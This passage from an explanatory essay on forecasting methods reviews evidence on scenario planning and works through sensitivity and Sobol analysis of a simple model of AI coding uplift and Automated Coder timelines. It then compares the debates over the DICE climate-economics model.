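The reply works for some decisions. If an investment pays off in all four scenarios, a company can make it without knowing which scenario is most likely. But if the investment pays off in two and loses money in the other two, the company needs at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is, and vivid stories will bias its guess. The reply also doesn't apply to scenarios written as predictions. *AI 2027* was written as a prediction, so a reader should apply the arithmetic of ten steps to it.

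Readers also find it hard to distinguish plausibility from probability. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 degree holders recruited online. Participants saw diagrams of the forces behind Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with the latest figure for each, then gave a high and a low value for a few months to a year ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values.

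The median house price was then about £264,000. With the word "probable", the average gap between the high and low values for house prices was £66,000 when the diagram was simple and £85,000 when it was complex. The corresponding gaps were £100,000 and £83,000 with "plausible", and £174,000 and £213,000 with "surprising". The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was barely significant for house prices and not significant for Covid deaths. The participants were not specialists and worked alone for about twenty minutes, so experts in a workshop might behave differently.

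If it doesn't, then when planners ask at stage 4 for the most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, people would name outcomes that are merely probable. A force with a narrow range looks less uncertain, so it could also miss the shortlist at stage 5. In the AI example, a group asked for a plausible low value for coding uplift in 2029 might never mention that uplift could stay close to its present level. Planners could easily ask for a surprising value instead. The experiment shows that this widens the range, but not that the wider range is more accurate.

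### What happens to decisions and forecasts

Phadnis and colleagues ran the largest test with professional decision-makers. They held three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing highways, rail lines, ports and other investments for the next 30 years. The agencies invited experts, including owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The researchers had already written four scenarios using the two-axis technique.

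Each expert first stated which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to scenarios, keeping a similar mix of backgrounds in each group. Each group spent the morning on its scenario, scoring investments with poker chips and vetoing any that seemed wasteful. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios. The experts answered the same questions again after the morning and after the afternoon.

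At a seaport workshop, participants had revised 70 percent of their judgements by the end of the day, but their average confidence hardly changed, going from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale from 0.5 to 1. A workshop at a state transport department gave a similar result. The workshops supported neither Schoemaker's finding nor Kuhn and Sniezek's.

The morning's scenario influenced which way the experts moved. Among judgements that changed at the seaport, 63 percent became more favourable when the investment was useful in the expert's scenario, compared with 47 percent for all investments. For wasteful investments, 69 percent became less favourable, compared with 53 percent overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the rest. Some of the shift may be experts agreeing with themselves, because the same experts voted on which investments were useful and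 then gave the opinions that the researchers measured. But if reading one scenario changes what experts recommend, the choice of axes matters a good deal, since it determines which scenarios they read.

In the workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between fixed projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. The share of their recommendations that went to the least flexible option fell from 65 percent before the scenarios to 50 percent afterwards. This is probably the best evidence that scenario planning changes decisions in the way its supporters hope. But there was no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The experts also weren't responsible for the results of their recommendations.

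Other evidence on decisions is weaker. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made students less sensitive to the wording of a choice. The students also rated their own decisions more highly, but self-ratings measure satisfaction more than quality. A 2001 field study found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

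One experiment did measure accuracy. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014) randomly assigned volunteers to one of two kinds of training, or to none, before a forecasting contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. One group spent about 45 minutes learning to generate more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid common mistakes, such as giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Another learned to use statistics from similar past cases and to average several estimates. The volunteers then forecast real political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

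The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scenario training improved accuracy over the first year, and statistical training improved it more. For people working alone, first-week forecasts averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with statistical training.

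These results are compatible with Tetlock's. The trainees had been warned about the mistake his experts made and taught to produce probabilities instead of stories. The questions also stayed open for about three months on average, so the gains may not carry over to a ten-year scenario. Still, a forecaster who uses scenarios would be wise to heed the same warning.

### Whether anyone has tested the choice of axes

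None of these experiments tested whether the two forces planners chose turned out to be the ones that mattered. They measured confidence, the coherence of probabilities, investment advice, satisfaction and, in one case, accuracy on short-range questions unrelated to the axes. Planners have also defined success in ways that do not require the axes to be right. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, identify three common aims of scenario work: understanding how events cause one another, challenging conventional thinking in an organisation, and improving decisions. In *Does the intuitive logics method – and its recent enhancements – produce “effective” scenarios?* (2013), they used existing literature to judge whether the method achieves these aims, so they could not test the choice of forces either.

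Reviews of the wider literature describe similar gaps. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) concluded that most writers explain how to do scenario planning and assert that it works, but rarely offer robust evidence for their recommendations. The European Environment Agency collected 52 studies that evaluated scenario planning and found too little research to give much guidance on making scenarios more useful to policymakers. It noted that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy when they lack support from the people involved or have little connection to the organisations that should use them.

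A group could test its choice of axes by saving the full list of driving forces with everyone's scores, including the forces that missed the shortlist, and returning to it some years later. The group couldn't rerun history to measure each force's effect, but it could rule out some explanations for a wrong forecast. For example, if coding uplift had grown as everyone expected and the Automated Coder had still arrived three years late, uplift could not explain the delay. The cause would have to be something lower on the list or missing from it.

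Agachi and colleagues propose a procedure that would produce most of the records needed for such a check. A group writes scenarios in the usual way, then identifies their drivers and the signals that would show which way each driver is moving. It turns the signals into questions with definite answers, keeps the questions with the highest value of information, and has forecasters assign probabilities to the answers. When an answer contradicts a key assumption, the group revises the scenarios.

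## Varying the assumptions in a model, singly and together

In a workshop, participants guess how strongly each driving force affects the outcome. A forecaster with a model can calculate the effect by changing an assumption and measuring how far the result moves. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) calls this sensitivity analysis and distinguishes it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is without finding out which assumptions are responsible. The 10, 50 and 90 percent dates for an Automated Coder are uncertainty analysis. Lifland's 10 and 90 percent dates are 43 years apart, but a reader can't tell from them which of the model's assumptions cause the gap.

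### A model with three numbers

The full AI Futures Model is too large to work through by hand, but the August 2026 update also contains a simple version with only three parameters. In it, the part of coding speed that AI adds, uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Lifland and colleagues list Kokotajlo's median estimate for each parameter:

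- present uplift, U = 2
- the doubling time of U − 1, d = 5 months
- the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, A = 20

At an uplift of 2, AI adds 1 to the speed of a programmer working alone. At an uplift of 20 it adds 19. Starting from 1 and doubling every five months, the added speed reaches 16 after 20 months and 19 a little over a month later. The general formula is

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

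The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, here 4.25. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which is May 2028 counting from mid-August 2026. Kokotajlo's published median is six months earlier because it comes from the full model and his own adjustments.

Each of the three values involved some judgement. Kokotajlo based U on METR's measurements, Anthropic's April staff survey and a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put the uplift for all AI research labour at 1.7. The uplift for coding alone is presumably higher.

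The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because the model in use at the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

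For A, the full model gives a median of 32. The forecasters lowered it to 20 because the full model omits a company's option to also use AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

### One assumption at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis moves one parameter to the ends of its range and keeps the others at their central values. Here U ranges from 1.2 (METR's upper figure) to 4 (the April survey's result), d from 3.5 to 7 months, and A from 10 to 32. The 7 and the 10 are illustrative and don't come from any study.

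| Parameter | Low value | High value | Months at low value | Months at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift, U | 1.2 | 4 | 33 | 13 | 20 |
| Doubling time, d | 3.5 months | 7 months | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Required uplift, A | 10 | 32 | 16 | 25 | 9 |

Analysts usually draw such a table as a tornado chart, with one horizontal bar per parameter and the longest bar on top. Here the top bar is present uplift. If two people agree on everything else, the one who believes METR's figure expects an Automated Coder in May 2029, and the one who believes Anthropic's staff expects it in September 2027.

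The effect of changing U is very uneven across its range. Raising U from 1.2 to 1.3 brings the date forward by three months, because it increases what AI adds by half. Raising it from 4 to 4.1 brings the date forward by about a week. An analyst who tests each parameter with a small change, such as 5 percent either way, can therefore get very different answers depending on the starting value.

The formula also helps explain the 26 months between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. To get a date 26 months later by changing only one of Kokotajlo's values, a forecaster would need a present uplift of 1.03, a doubling time of 11 months, or a required uplift of about 700. A required uplift of 700 is absurd, and hardly anyone at an AI company would accept a present uplift of 1.03. An 11-month doubling time is conceivable but far from the survey figures. If the simple model is a fair guide to the full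 one, the gap probably comes from several differences.

### All eight combinations

Nothing guarantees that only one parameter will be away from its central value. With two values for each of three parameters there are eight combinations, few enough to run them all:

| Present uplift, U | Required uplift, A | Months if d = 3.5 | Months if d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| 1.2 | 32 | 25.5 | 50.9 |
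| 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 11.8 | 23.6 |

The eight combinations give results from 5.5 to 51 months, or from February 2027 to November 2030. Five of them fall outside the 13 to 33 months covered by the one-at-a-time table. The early end already looks relevant. In November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone beyond the Automated Coder, was February 2027. The earliest date in the one-at-a-time table is seven months later.

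Running every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten parameters with three values each give 59,049 combinations. For larger models, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from its range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times.

### Dividing the spread among the assumptions

The eight results average 23.3 months. Their variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is 201. The square root of the variance, 14 months, is easier to picture, but only variances can be split into parts that add up to the whole. A Sobol index is the share of this variance that is due to one parameter. It is named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who published it in 1993, although Karl Pearson had proposed the same measure in 1905.

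The first-order index covers what a parameter does alone. For a result Y and a parameter Xi, it is

Var(E[Y|Xi]) / Var(Y)

E[Y|Xi] is the average result when Xi has a fixed value and everything else varies. For present uplift, the four runs with U = 1.2 average 33.5 months and the four with U = 4 average 13.0. The variance of those two averages is 105, which is 0.52 of the total variance of 201. Saltelli and colleagues describe this ratio as the fraction by which the variance would be expected to shrink if somebody could fix that parameter.

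The reduction is an expected value because its actual size depends on what U turns out to be. If U were 4, the remaining results would run from 5.5 to 23.6 months. If U were 1.2, they would run from 19 to 51 months, a range only about 30 percent narrower than the original.

The total-order index adds the parameter's interactions with the others:

E[Var(Y|all but Xi)] / Var(Y)

The reverse calculation holds every parameter except U fixed, measures how much the result varies as U changes, and averages that variance over all the settings of the other parameters. Changing U produces a variance of 187 when d is 7 and 47 when d is 3.5. The average is 117, which is 0.58 of the total variance.

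| Parameter | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Present uplift, U | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Doubling time, d | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Required uplift, A | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.93, and the remaining 0.07 comes from interactions, mostly between U and d. A lower present uplift means more doublings are needed, so a longer doubling time adds more delay. U and A don't interact, because the logarithm turns their ratio into a difference, so changing one shifts the number of doublings by the same amount whatever the value of the other. The total-order indices add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every parameter involved.

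A high first-order index marks a parameter worth researching, while a total-order index close to zero means that the forecaster can fix the parameter at any value in its range. None of the three parameters here has a total-order index that low, though A's comes closest.

Eight runs use only the ends of the ranges, which exaggerates the spread. If d is instead equally likely to be anywhere in its range, and U − 1 and A − 1 equally likely to be anywhere in theirs on a logarithmic scale, the first-order indices become 0.55, 0.31 and 0.11, and interactions fall to about 0.02. The ranking stays the same, but the standard deviation drops from 14 months to 8.

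### What one-at-a-time analysis misses

In the uplift model, the one-at-a-time table and the Sobol indices rank the assumptions in the same order. The table only understates how early or late the date could be. In other models, varying one assumption at a time can mislead an analyst much more.

In an invented example, automating coding brings an Automated Coder forward by 24 months, but only if computing power for experiments also grows fast. The forecaster's central case assumes neither. Adding either one alone leaves the date unchanged, so neither appears to matter when the assumptions are varied one at a time. Adding both brings the date forward by 24 months. If the four combinations are weighted equally, each assumption has a first-order index of one third and the interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance, so each has a total-order index of two thirds.

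Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how few of the possible combinations an analyst tests by varying one parameter at a time. If three parameters are the dimensions of a cube, with the central case in the middle, moving one parameter to the end of its range reaches the centre of a face, but never a corner, where all three are at their extremes. All the points tested this way lie within a sphere that just touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. In ten dimensions, the equivalent sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the cube. The method covers even less than that, because it only tests points along a few straight lines inside the sphere.

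The method is popular anyway. Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields, from medicine to economics. After they removed duplicates and papers without a usable analysis, 280 remained. In 42 percent of these, the researchers had not properly explored the range of their inputs. Saltelli and colleagues chose highly cited papers because others copy them, and reasoned that ordinary practice was no better.

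That count measures how often researchers used a method that can fail, not how often it failed. Moving one parameter at a time gives the right answer if a model is linear, and many models are roughly linear over modest ranges. But nobody can know whether a complicated model is roughly linear without varying its parameters together. A compromise that needs relatively few model runs is to repeat the one-at-a-time exercise from many starting points. If a parameter's effect changes a lot between starting points, the parameter interacts with another or its effect is nonlinear.

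Saltelli and colleagues also complain that researchers, especially in economics, often publish an uncertainty analysis and call it a sensitivity analysis. Readers of AI forecasts should watch for the same mistake. A wide range of dates accompanied by the statement "The results are sensitive to our assumptions" doesn't show which assumptions drive the results.

### The ranges decide the ranking

A Sobol index describes a model together with the ranges chosen for it. In the uplift model, the ranking depends heavily on the lowest plausible value of U, and the evidence for 1.2 is weaker than it looks.

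The figure comes from Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. They paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier round took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, an uplift of 1.2. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, an uplift of 1.04.

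The confidence interval for the first group ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more, so the data were compatible with both an uplift of 1.6 and no uplift at all. If uplift is 1, the formula never produces an Automated Coder, since doubling a gain of zero gives zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

The 1.2 figure is also out of date, because it describes tools from late 2025 and the model needs the uplift in August 2026. If U was 1.2 in November 2025 and the doubling time was five months, nine months of growth would bring it to 1.7. That happens to match Greenblatt's estimate, and it makes 1.7 a more reasonable low end than 1.2. The table shows each parameter's share of the variance for several ranges of U, with the ranges for d and A unchanged.

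| Range for U | Share due to U | Share due to d | Share due to A | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 to 4 | 64% | 23% | 5% | 8% |
| 1.2 to 4 | 52% | 30% | 11% | 7% |
| 1.7 to 4 | 32% | 40% | 23% | 6% |
| 1.7 to 2.5 | 10% | 60% | 26% | 4% |

Raising the low end of the range for present uplift from 1.2 to 1.7 makes the doubling time the main driver. If the high end also comes down to 2.5, on the grounds that staff surveys exaggerate, present uplift falls to last place. The ranking changes because the range for present uplift narrows, not because anything about AI has changed. A parameter that people know well can't cause much of the spread, however strongly it acts in the formula.

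The same trick works on the other parameters. If d could be as short as two months, the uncorrected figure from the staff surveys, its bar in the tornado chart would grow to 21 months and become longer than U's.

This gives a forecaster a lot of room to make a favourite assumption look decisive, perhaps unintentionally. The best protection is to write down the ranges, with a reason for each end, before running the model. The AI Futures Project did something similar for its central values. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing those values, and disclosed that Lifland had looked at the simple model's output before setting his uplift parameters. Readers can also try their own ranges in about a minute, because the formula is so short.

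Correlation between parameters is harder to handle. The standard reading of Sobol indices assumes independent parameters, but here the present uplift and the doubling time are correlated. The adjustment of METR's figure from 1.2 to 1.7 used a doubling time of five months. With 3.5 months it would have given 2.2, and with seven months 1.5. A forecaster who expects fast growth should therefore also expect a higher present uplift, so early dates are likelier than they appear when the eight runs get equal weight. As the simplest remedy, the forecaster could make the uplift in November 2025 the parameter and calculate the present uplift from it and the doubling time.

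The ranking also depends on the outcome. Suppose the question is whether an Automated Coder will arrive by the end of 2027. It does in three of the eight runs in the original table, all of them with U = 4. For this outcome U has a first-order index of 0.60, d and A have 0.07 each, and interactions account for 0.27. The doubling time accounts for 30 percent of the variance in the date, but it affects the yes-or-no answer only when present uplift is high. An official who has to be ready by 2028 and an economist who wants a best guess at the year should therefore research different assumptions, even if they use the same model and the same ranges.

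### Influence and ease of investigation

An assumption with a large effect may not be the best one to investigate, because some questions are much harder to answer than others. Present uplift, for example, has a true value today, unlike most things forecasters worry about, but several expensive attempts have failed to measure it precisely.

After the problems with their experiment, Becker and colleagues considered giving every developer the same fixed task, so that nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this kind. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

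The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't give the uplift over working without AI. If the older model's uplift was 1.2, the newer one's would be about 2.2, and the added speed (uplift minus 1) would have doubled about 2.5 times between them. If the older model's uplift was 2, the newer one's would be 3.6, and the added speed would have doubled only about 1.4 times. So a forecaster still needs a comparison with working without AI, and fewer and fewer developers will agree to work without it.

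METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team had access to internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Their central estimate was that progress had doubled in speed, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

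Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. The team was also measuring the speed of AI progress as a whole rather than coding uplift. Computing power limits progress too, so overall progress 1.7 times as fast implies that staff work considerably more than 1.7 times as fast.

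Staff surveys are much cheaper, but they are poor evidence about the level of uplift. In its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier finding that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

Surveys could be more useful for estimating the doubling time than the level. If staff always report twice the true value of U − 1, they get the level wrong but the doubling time exactly right. The Anthropic surveys can't quite be used this way yet, because the 1.25 was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 was a geometric mean from a later survey.

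Asking the same people the same question every month would fix that and take only a few minutes of their time. Starting from an uplift of 2, they should report about 4.3 after six months if the doubling time is 3.5 months, 3.3 if it is five, and 2.8 if it is seven. Six months of answers might be enough to distinguish a doubling time of 3.5 months from one of seven, but probably not five from seven. The method would still fail if staff exaggerated more and more as excitement about AI grew.

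Better knowledge of the doubling time, d, could help a good deal even where U has the larger index. With U between 1.2 and 4, ruling out doubling times longer than five months would cut the variance of the eight results from 201 to 97. Ruling out present uplifts below 1.7, while keeping the full range for d, would cut it to 96. The two findings would help a forecaster almost equally, and a regular questionnaire may be enough to get the one about the doubling time.

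The required uplift is the hardest of the three to investigate. Nobody can observe what uplift corresponds to an Automated Coder until a company has one, so a forecaster can only reason about it or rely on a larger model. This matters little now, because A accounts for only about a tenth of the variance. But its share rises as people learn more about the other two, reaching 26 percent in the last row of the table of ranges, more than twice the share of present uplift.

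## What climate economics found when it tested its models

Climate economists have argued for decades about the assumptions that drive their models' results. They use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate, to compare climate policies. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus has developed since the early 1990s. DICE treats the whole world as one region. Economic output produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. Nordhaus uses the model to calculate which path of investment and emission cuts maximizes people's welfare over several centuries.

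### The Stern Review against DICE

In 2006 a review for the British government, led by the economist Nicholas Stern, concluded that strong, early cuts in emissions would cost much less than the damage they prevented. Nordhaus's results favoured modest cuts at first and deeper ones later. *Debating Climate Economics*, a report on the dispute, quotes him as writing that the review's "radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting".

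Discounting converts future costs into present ones. At a rate of 3 percent a year, £103 next year is worth £100 today. For effects that last generations, economists usually build the rate r from three numbers:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later. The variable g is growth in consumption per head, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

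| | ρ | η | g | r | Value today of a $100 loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 47 cents |

The two sides' valuations of the same future loss differ by a factor of 53. Because most climate damage lies far in the future, Nordhaus's numbers make it hard to justify spending much today to prevent it.

In his 2006 blog post *Sensitivity analysis*, the economist John Quiggin picked out pure time preference as the Review's crucial parameter. We can check this with the formula by swapping one value at a time, starting first from Stern's numbers and then from Nordhaus's.

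| Value swapped for the other side's | Starting from Stern ($24.90) | Starting from Nordhaus ($0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, ρ | $6.32 | $1.80 |
| Value of extra income, η | $6.97 | $3.21 |
| Growth, g | $12.51 | $1.80 |

Starting from Stern's values, swapping in Nordhaus's ρ changes the combined rate r the most, though only by a small margin. Starting from Nordhaus's values, swapping in Stern's η changes r the most by a wide margin, because η multiplies a higher growth rate. The results depend on r, and no single swap closes the gap from either side.

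In 2007 Nordhaus reran the full DICE model with discounting close to Stern's, and the best carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold, from roughly $35 to $360 per ton of carbon. He also tried Stern's ρ with a higher η, chosen to keep the interest rate near the 5 percent he took from markets. *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* (Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues, 2014) reports that the cost of emitting a ton then came out at about a tenth of the figure the Stern Review implied. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that future people count as much as we do and still end up close to Nordhaus's policy.

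The argument is partly about values, so measurements of the climate can't settle it. Stern set ρ close to zero on ethical grounds, allowing only for a small chance each year that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose ρ and η together to match the returns that investors earn. His choice also involves a value judgement, because it is an ethical question whether governments should copy investors when they weigh the interests of people not yet born.

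The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took neither side. In Weitzman (2007), *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, he was sceptical of the Review's formal analysis and agreed that its result came mainly from a very low discount rate, but argued that economists were much less sure of the right rate than they had assumed. This uncertainty brings the effective rate below the average of the possible rates, because a lower rate gives future losses a much larger present value. If 1.4 and 5.5 percent each have an even chance of being right, the expected present value of the $100 loss is the average of $24.90 and $0.47, or $12.69, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 2.1 percent. Using the average rate of 3.45 percent would give only $3.36.

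The Review's team and its critics replied to each other with sensitivity analyses, always changing one input at a time. Andrea Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres examined these exchanges in their 2010 paper "Sensitivity analysis didn't help". According to Anderson and colleagues, Saltelli and d'Hombres found that such analyses had not helped either side support its conclusions. Varying all the inputs together would have shown how much of the result depended on discounting, but not which discount rate was right.

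Changing the structure of DICE could also lead to Stern's conclusion. In *An Even Sterner Review*, Sterner and Persson (2008) argued that as factories produce more and nature is damaged, things like clean water and intact ecosystems should become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, which makes their loss costlier. Adding these price changes to DICE could justify about as much extra emission cutting as a low discount rate. A reader who followed only the argument over the discount rate would have missed this, since DICE had no input for relative prices.

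### Testing every input in DICE

Nordhaus had already tested DICE for his 2008 book. Drawing on earlier studies, he picked eight inputs and raised each by one to six standard deviations. Anderson and colleagues point out that the inputs' ranking depended on the step size. Between one and three standard deviations, productivity growth and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) swapped places twice when ranked by their effect on the cost of carbon. The eight inputs did not include ρ or η.

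Two groups later ran global sensitivity analyses on the same version of DICE. In *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (2014), Butler, Reed and colleagues held the emission cuts in climate policies fixed, varied everything else, and calculated Sobol indices. They wanted to know how badly a policy could go wrong if the world differed from the one it was designed for.

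Patrick Reed had presented preliminary results of this work two years earlier in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (Reed 2012), which describes more than 8 million runs with 31 inputs varied together. The table gives the share of the variance in total costs due to three of the inputs, first alone and then with interactions.

| Input | No real climate policy | Nordhaus's optimal policy | CO₂ held at double its old level | Warming held to 2°C |
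|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage exponent | 11% / 59% | 11% / 45% | 10% / 34% | not a main driver |
| Climate sensitivity | 8% / 46% | 11% / 43% | 13% / 38% | 9% / 18% |
| Savings rate | 6% / 38% | 13% / 41% | 21% / 44% | 34% / 48% |

The damage exponent sets how steeply losses rise with temperature. In DICE it is 2, so twice the warming does four times the damage. Without climate policy, the exponent accounts for 11 percent of the variance by itself and 59 percent when its interactions with other assumptions are included, because a steeper curve adds little damage if the planet warms by one degree and a great deal if it warms by four. Varying one assumption at a time around a mild central case would probably make the exponent look unimportant.

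The drivers also change with the policy. Under the 2°C policy, the damage exponent has little warming to act on, and the savings rate matters most. The price of the technology that replaces fossil fuels also becomes important, with a total share of 14 percent. So the assumptions that drive the cost of climate change depend on what governments do. The same must be true of AI forecasts that leave open whether governments slow development.

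Reed also found that the central case could be atypical. With every input at its central value, the policy that holds CO₂ at double its old level costs 3.6 percent of consumption a century from now. The median cost across the runs was 6.8 percent, and only 14 percent of runs had a cost below 3.6 percent. These shares are not probabilities of real outcomes, because the group drew the inputs from ranges without claiming to know how likely each value was. Still, in a model like this, it is a mistake to set every assumption to its best estimate and treat the result as the best estimate too.

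Anderson and colleagues varied all 51 of DICE's inputs at once over 10,000 runs and ranked the inputs by a measure called δ. To calculate δ, an analyst fixes one input, measures how far the whole distribution of results shifts, and averages that shift over the values the input could take. δ is 0 if the input doesn't affect the result, and it can't exceed 1. Unlike a Sobol index, it still works when inputs are correlated or when a few extreme results dominate the variance. The table gives the ranks of six inputs for four outputs.

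| Input | Cost of carbon, 2005 | Emissions, 2105 | Temperature, 2105 | Welfare across generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share in production | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Damage exponent | 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Value of extra income, η | 4 | 11 | 19 | 1 |
| Starting productivity | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Pure time preference, ρ | 9 | 15 | 29 | 6 |

The most influential input is different for each output. η ranks 19th for temperature, so someone predicting temperature can ignore it, but someone judging a policy by the welfare of all generations should examine it first.

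None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any output, even though he knew the model best. This is the nearest thing to a test of ranking by judgement, the method that scenario planners use in workshops. Butler and colleagues similarly found that when experts narrowed down the inputs, they misclassified some of the important ones.

But the test wasn't quite fair to Nordhaus, because Anderson and colleagues varied every input by 10 percent either way, as if all were equally uncertain. Nordhaus presumably chose inputs that were uncertain as well as influential. Economists have measured capital's share of income for a long time, while estimates of climate sensitivity differ by a factor of two or more. The equal ranges also left out the widely debated disagreement over ρ. A 10 percent range around Nordhaus's value runs from 1.35 to 1.65 percent, and Stern's value was 0.1 percent. Unsurprisingly,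 ρ ranked only ninth for the cost of carbon. Repeating the analysis with ranges of 5 and 20 percent gave consistent results, but those ranges didn't include Stern's value either.

A forecaster can apply this by first running the model with equal ranges for every input, to find inputs with a strong effect that nobody had thought about, and then running it again with ranges that cover what informed people believe.

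### Running the same experiment on several models

Every result so far came from one model. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared six, including DICE, to find out whether results differ more because the models are built differently or because the right input values are uncertain.

The researchers varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. Each team ran its model on all 125 combinations of five values for each input. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and ran the Monte Carlo simulation on the formulas, so they didn't have to run the slow models a million times. The distributions for the inputs came from demographers' projections, climate studies and a survey that 13 economists completed in full.

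Productivity growth dominated most results. Widening its distribution by half increased the spread of temperatures in 2100 by about 28 percent, compared with 19 percent for climate sensitivity and about 3 percent for population. Compounding explains much of this. The economists' uncertainty about annual productivity growth had a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points, and growth that is one standard deviation higher every year for 90 years makes people 2.7 times as rich. For population growth the standard deviation was 0.22 points, which makes the population only about a fifth larger over the same period. AI forecasts contain growth rates too, and a small disagreement about one of them can become large if the forecast runs for long enough.

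The study's answer to its main question depends on which model output is measured. Gillingham and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the models' average results with the total standard deviation. Squaring that ratio gives the share of the variance that comes from differences between the models.

| Output | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance due to model differences |
|---|---|---|
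| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| Climate damage, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

For temperature, the models give nearly the same results, and the inputs cause almost all the spread. For the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one extra ton of emissions in today's money, the choice of model matters more than all three inputs together. The median cost was $18 a ton in DICE, $15 in the WITCH model and $2 in the FUND model, which has a much milder damage function. Varying the three inputs in DICE alone would not have shown how much the choice of model matters.

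The comparison could only vary inputs that every model contains, though. Gillingham and colleagues had hoped to include an input for energy technology but could not find one that fitted all six models. They left out uncertainty about damage because only three of the models calculate damage. The finding that inputs matter more than structure therefore holds for three selected inputs and for outputs that don't depend on damage.

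Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the models' central projections may also agree partly because modellers have compared them many times and may have revised them to match. The models diverged sharply once the inputs moved away from their central values. Gillingham and colleagues therefore warn against treating the spread between models as a measure of uncertainty. For temperature in 2100, that spread understated total uncertainty almost fourfold. Similarly, the three medians in the AI Futures Project's August forecasts lie far closer together than Lifland's own early and late dates.

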